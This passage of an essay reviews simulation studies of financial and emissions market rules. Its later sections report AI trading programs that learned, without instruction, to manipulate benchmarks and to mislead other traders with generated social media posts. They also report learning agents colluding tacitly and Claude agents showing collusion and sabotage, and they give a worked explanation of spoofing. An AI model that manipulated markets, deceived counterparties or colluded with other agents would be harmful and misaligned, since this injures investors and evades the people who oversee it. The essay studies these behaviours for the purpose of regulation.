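Poledna, Thurner and colleagues (2014), in *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies*, made that case with an agent-based model. In the model, investment funds borrow from a bank to buy an asset when it is cheap. Borrowing magnifies their losses. A fund that puts up $20 and borrows $80 loses 5 percent of its own money when the asset falls by 1 percent. The Basel-style rule lets funds borrow more when prices are calm and less when they are volatile. After a shock, the rule can therefore force many funds to sell at once, which lowers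 the price further and forces more sales. Compared with a simple cap on borrowing, the rule reduced defaults when the cap was low but increased them when it was high.

The funds in this model follow a fixed heuristic. Each fund's level of aggression determines how much it buys at a given price, and the fund doesn't become more cautious when the rule changes. Poledna and colleagues answer the usual complaint that such behaviour is arbitrary by noting that law or contract dictates some of it, including the bank's demands for repayment. This is a good defence of the forced sales but a weaker one of the borrowing that comes before them, because a fund that expects to have to sell in a crisis has a reason to borrow less.

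Cheng (2020) examined the criticism in *Agent-based Models for Analyzing Strategic Adaptations to Government Regulation*, a dissertation that Wellman supervised, using one model of an asset market and another of a debt market. Cheng used EGTA to let banks adapt to the rules, found the Basel regulations "largely beneficial for financial stability", and says the game-theoretic analysis was crucial to this finding. The clearest test of this claim is to run one model twice, first with fixed behaviour and then with strategic banks. The disagreement with Poledna and colleagues does not prove it on its own, since two models can disagree for many reasons.

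Lenders also choose whom to trust, which Pranav Dandekar, Ashish Goel, Wellman and Bryce Wiedenbeck studied in *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (2015). In a credit network, strangers can trade by passing IOUs along a chain of people who trust each other. If Ann accepts Ben's IOUs and Ben accepts Carla's, Carla can buy from Ann through Ben. Each agent decides how much credit to offer, weighing the trade it makes possible against the risk of default. In simulations where agents knew most about those socially close to them, credit flowed through a central member only when defaults were fairly rare. Otherwise agents mostly lent to those close to them. A modeller who fixed the network in advance would have missed this change.

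### Who pays for cleaner cars

Emissions trading lets a company that pollutes less than the rules allow sell credits to one that pollutes more. The usual argument for it is that companies cut pollution where doing so costs least. *Cap-and-Trade Emissions Regulation* (Cheng, Engel and Wellman, 2019) tests this argument on the American car market, where a few large manufacturers set their own prices.

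Cheng and colleagues' main model has three manufacturers and 14 vehicles. Ford partly funded the work and supplied estimates of costs and consumer demand based on real data. Each vehicle earns or uses up credits according to its emissions, and a manufacturer's balance for the year cannot be negative. The researchers compared a market without regulation, a rule that each manufacturer had to meet alone, and a rule that let manufacturers trade credits. In every case, the manufacturers set prices to maximise their own profit, given their rivals' prices.

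Trading reduced the overall cost of the regulation, but manufacturers received most of the benefit. The manufacturer that could make clean vehicles most cheaply sold credits and gave up on high-polluting trucks. Its largest rival bought credits and gave up on low-polluting cars. Each then faced less competition for the vehicles it still sold, and prices rose. Total profits were at least as high as without regulation, while consumers were much worse off. Cheng's dissertation describes this as using emissions trading to "coordinate price hikes", although the manufacturers in the model never make an agreement. Each finds it profitable to leave part of the market to the other.

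An analyst who held prices and product ranges constant would have found the saving but not who received it. The result was weaker when the manufacturers were more strategic. In the first version of trading, they took the price of credits as given, but Cheng and colleagues then let each one choose among 12 bidding strategies and used EGTA to find an equilibrium. The two largest manufacturers held out for a better price, so they traded fewer credits and competed more for truck buyers. In one setting their profits fell by 4 and 10 percent, while the smallest manufacturer's rose by 5 percent. Consumers gained slightly, though total surplus fell.

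These totals leave out the value of cleaner air. The model also keeps the range of vehicles and their costs fixed, so a manufacturer cannot respond by designing a cheaper electric car. Over several years, such a response could matter more than any bidding strategy.

### Comparison with real markets

All these results describe simulated markets. Ford's data made the car study more realistic but did not test whether the predicted prices were right. Direct tests are difficult because, as Wellman and Wah note, market records do not show traders' strategies or their surplus. Wah, Wright and Wellman instead checked whether their conclusions about market makers held across many simulated environments. This reduces the risk that the conclusions depend on one unusual set of numbers, but it would not expose a mistake that all the environments share.

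Some of the history of real call markets is unfavourable to the simulation. Wah, Hurd and Wellman cite a study of the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, which moved some stocks from periodic to continuous trading. The stocks that still traded by call auction lost volume, and the researchers concluded that investors preferred continuous trading. The Taiwan Futures Exchange began matching orders at intervals in 1998, shortened the interval from 30 seconds to 10, and then switched to mostly continuous trading in 2002. Both cases suggest that real investors may value immediate trading more than the simulated traders did, but neither is conclusive. Investors in Tel Aviv, for example, were choosing between different stocks, while the simulated traders chose between two markets for the same security.

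## Judging market rules when AI agents take part

The simulated traders in Wellman's market studies chose from short lists of strategies that researchers had written. A trading program that uses reinforcement learning has no such list, and instead tries many actions under the current rules and repeats the profitable ones. If the rules change, further training will lead it to different actions. Suppose a regulator bans traders from cancelling an order within one second of placing it. In a simulation with fixed heuristics, the very short-lived orders disappear. A learning trader may discover that cancelling after 1.1 seconds is almost as profitable. A policy test that holds behaviour fixed leaves out this search, which is likely to be the most important response when a program is built to find whatever makes money.

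### The Senate testimony and the "AI loophole"

Wellman raised the issue at a Senate hearing on AI in finance on 20 September 2023. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) described algorithmic trading as the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes part of the economy. He used "autonomous agents" to mean AI systems that make decisions without a human in the loop. Trading firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much AI they use. This secrecy was a major reason for his group to study trading strategies in the open.

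Wellman told the senators that research should separate helpful algorithmic trading practices from harmful ones and identify market rules that would encourage the helpful ones. He gave market making as an example of a helpful practice and latency arbitrage as a harmful one. To stop latency arbitrage, he recommended clearing markets at fixed intervals, such as every half-second. He said this would improve both fairness and efficiency, although his group's simulations gave mixed results on total surplus.

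The testimony cited work by Wellman's group showing that a program whose only objective was profit could learn to manipulate a financial benchmark, which is a price that determines the value of something else. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every dollar by which a share's closing price rises. The trader might buy heavily just before the close, push the price up by $1, and lose $3,000 on the shares when the price falls back, for a net gain of $7,000. Under a profit objective, that $7,000 counts the same as money earned by good forecasting.

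In the Senate Banking Committee transcript *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025), Senator Chris Van Hollen asked how this happens. Wellman replied that a system using reinforcement learning will "naturally stumble on" manipulative actions as a way to make profits. Even a developer who wanted to avoid manipulation would find it very hard to rule out. The demonstration shows that a program can learn to manipulate without instruction, but not how often real trading programs do.

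Much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent, so it may not cover a program that learned to manipulate markets without anyone intending it. Wellman calls this an "AI loophole". Legislators generally wrote existing laws assuming that people make the decisions, and those laws may hold nobody accountable when a program decides. He told Van Hollen that, according to his law school colleagues, the legal position was "at best unclear".

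Another witness, Daniel Gorfine, thought existing law might reach further. Gorfine had been chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets. A firm that wilfully avoided building in controls sounded "reckless" to him, and he thought recklessness might come close to intent, though he had not researched this. His argument applies more clearly to a firm that ignores a known danger than to one that tests its program carefully and still misses the problem.

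The size of the loophole also depends on how legislators wrote the law. Melissa Koide, who runs the research organisation FinRegLab, agreed with Senator Elizabeth Warren that a lender remains responsible for outcomes that violate the law and cannot blame its AI for discrimination. A law that prohibits an outcome can apply to a firm whether a person or a program made the decision, but one that requires proof of intent is harder to apply to a program.

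Gorfine wanted regulators to wait to act until they had identified actual risks, but Wellman told the Senate Banking Committee that acting before a risk materialises is sometimes essential to avoid terrible outcomes. Simulation is particularly useful for acting early, because there are no records of a harm that has not happened yet. Wellman also suggested subjecting AI tools to inspection, testing and "sandbox exercises", meaning trials in a controlled setting.

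### How traders respond to false orders

In spoofing, a trader manipulates a market by placing large orders without intending to trade, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Congress banned it in 2010. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation. His program had allegedly placed about $200 million worth of orders betting that the market would fall, then replaced or changed them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

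Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, used EGTA to study how other traders respond. Traders in their simulation could choose among 11 strategies. Seven ignored the order book, the list of offers waiting for a match. The other four learned from it, by using recent successful and unsuccessful orders to estimate f(p), the probability that an order at price p will lead to a trade. A buyer who values the security at v then bids the price that maximises

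(v − p) × f(p).

Suppose v is $10. A bid of $8 with a 50 percent chance of success has an expected gain of $1.00, and a bid of $9 with an 80 percent chance has an expected gain of $0.80, so the buyer bids $8. A spoofer can raise the price the buyer offers, without buying anything, by placing false buy orders. If those orders make the buyer think the $8 bid has only a 30 percent chance, its expected gain falls to $0.60 and the buyer bids $9 instead.

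Wang and Wellman simulated nine market environments, each with 28 traders and with 65, for a total of 18 markets. They ran every strategy profile 20,000 times. Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the order book in 16 of the 18 markets. Giving traders the option to learn from the order book generally increased surplus and kept prices closer to the security's underlying value.

The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a false order for 200 units just below the highest genuine bid. The smaller markets had only about 12 orders waiting on each side, so the false order was far larger than real demand. The spoofer moved the order whenever the best bid changed and could react instantly in the model, so the order never traded.

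When Wang and Wellman kept traders' strategies fixed, spoofing raised prices. Traders who learned from the order book lost more than the others gained, so the two groups' combined surplus fell. When traders could choose their strategies again, fewer generally relied on the order book, but some still did in most markets. Total surplus was usually lower than without spoofing, although the effect was unclear in some of the larger markets where traders had very poor information about the security's value.

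A modeller who held strategies fixed would therefore have overstated how many traders the spoofer could mislead. But a modeller who assumed that traders would stop reading the order book would also have been wrong, because real orders still carry useful information. Traders can profit from reading the book even when some orders are false, so the spoofer can still deceive some of them.

Wang and Wellman tested a manipulator that bought, waited and sold, with or without spoofing in between. Spoofing raised its average profit modestly, from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones.

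The study falls short of Wellman's own standard because the spoofer follows a fixed heuristic while everyone else adapts. A real manipulator could change tactics as traders became more suspicious or regulators improved their surveillance. In his testimony, Wellman called this contest between manipulators and regulators an arms race, because manipulators can use each advance in detection to get better at evading it. In his group's studies, evading detection also weakened the manipulation, so surveillance can reduce the harm even from manipulators it fails to catch. Wellman was not sure that evasion would always have this effect.

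### Misleading posts

A trader can also use a language model to mislead other traders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders. One trader used reinforcement learning to choose how much to buy or sell and, in some runs, how positive or negative its next social media post should be. A small language model then wrote the post. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall tone.

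Byrd gave the learning trader only the goal of maximising its reward, with no information about what its actions meant. It still learned to use its posts to push the other trader in a profitable direction. Across eight stocks and one fund, its average profit was about $803 when it could post and $533 when it could not, a 50 percent increase. Profit increased for seven of the nine, but results for most of them varied by more than $1,000 from run to run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

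The trader that read the posts could not learn to distrust them. Byrd acknowledges this limitation and suggests using a trader that learns instead, to find out how much manipulation it takes before the trader ignores the feed. Wang and Wellman asked the same question about the order book. Until someone answers it for social media, the 50 percent figure describes manipulation of a trader that cannot learn to ignore the feed.

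### Collusion without an agreement

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have studied what happens when several learning traders take part in the same market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The traders are speculators with information about an asset's value. Each uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and updates it after every outcome.

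If the speculators compete, they trade aggressively on their information and erode each other's profits. They would all earn more by holding back. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, reports experiments in which the programs learned to hold back without communicating. They did so when random trading by others created little noise in the market and when it created a lot, but not at intermediate levels.

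When noise was low, the speculators learned that trading too aggressively would push the price past a threshold and provoke aggressive trading from the others. When noise was high, they held back because aggressive strategies had, by chance, done badly early in training, and they rarely tried them again. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

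The later experiments gave the programs some ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that includes positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. After good news, the AI speculators bought together, drove the price above the asset's value and then sold to these investors. This is hard to coordinate because each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan once the bubble is large, and the others can do little to punish a defector if no large bubble forms. The programs nevertheless learned to do it without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, their strategies made the market considerably more fragile.

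These results support Wellman's view that a policy test must let agents respond to the rules and to each other, but they also raise problems for his method. Goldstein points out that researchers have not established the usual ideas of equilibrium for large learning algorithms. Equilibrium analysis can handle collusion that depends on the threat of retaliation, but only if the analyst's candidate strategies include ones that react to past prices. Most of the Michigan market studies used random-offer strategies and would have missed this kind of collusion. Artificial stupidity is harder to fit into equilibrium analysis, because a speculator may be able to earn more by switching to a strategy it gave up too soon. A regret test could reveal the mistake, but an analyst who reported only equilibria would not have predicted it.

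Goldstein also argues that experiments on AI traders carry over to real markets more readily than experiments on people, because the programs cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. This argument is reasonable if the same program faces the same conditions, but it does not show that trading firms use programs like these, or that real investors would keep chasing prices after repeated losses. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) have since begun to study markets in which human traders anticipate and respond to the AI's actions.

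### Whether language-model agents behave strategically

The programs in the Wharton experiments learned by trading in the same market where researchers then observed them. An agent built on a general-purpose language model may have instructions from its owner but no training in the market it enters. Such an agent could correctly predict what others will do and still choose a poor response. An equilibrium would then describe behaviour that would serve the agents well, rather than their actual behaviour.

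Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence for this objection. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another like a tool, sending a request and receiving a result. They had more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals, and this weakness matters for anyone using equilibrium as a forecast.

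Agents did better in a simple market. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes. Claude agents then haggled over the books on their behalf. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents put 61 percent of pairs in the same order as their owners did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

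Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A modeller therefore cannot predict what a language-model agent will do from its owner's goal alone. EGTA can allow for this by treating each combination of model and instructions as a separate strategy, and repeated runs like Anthropic's could be used to fill in the payoff table.

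Wellman's side can reply that competition and training push agents towards whatever is profitable. The benchmark program, Byrd's trader and the Wharton speculators are good evidence about training, since all three found profitable strategies nobody had taught them. They are weaker evidence about language models. In Byrd's experiment, for example, the language model only wrote the posts, while a separate learning program decided what tone would be profitable. Artificial stupidity also shows that training can leave an agent stuck with a poor strategy.

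Competition works only if people notice that their agent is doing badly. An earlier Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, suggests they may not. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the agent used Anthropic's Opus model and $38 when it used the weaker Haiku. Yet people rated their deals as about equally fair whichever model represented them. A consumer who can't see the loss has no reason to switch agents, so equilibrium is a less plausible guide to how a shopper's agent will behave than to how a trading firm's will.

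Equilibrium also helps when agents are changing quickly. A forecast based on the mistakes of this year's language models may be wrong once firms adopt next year's, whereas an equilibrium shows where more capable agents might end up. A regulator could therefore test a proposed rule with equilibrium strategies and again with the language-model agents that people actually use. If the rule performs better than the alternatives in both tests, the choice does not depend on how strategic the agents are. The second test is easier with programs than with people because researchers can copy programs and run them as often as they like. However, firms would have to let the regulator use their agents, and the secrecy Wellman described to the Senate is an obstacle to that.

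Both tests also require the analyst to know each agent's goals. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents may learn how humans respond while humans cannot reliably anticipate the agents or verify their objectives from outside. If he is right, an analyst could calculate an equilibrium correctly and still get the forecast wrong, because the agents' goals were not the ones assumed. He recommends simpler and more robust rules for central banks, and separate markets that preserve a human fallback. In a simulation, an analyst could look for robust rules by varying the agents' goals as well as their strategies, and favouring rules that still work when the assumed goals are wrong.
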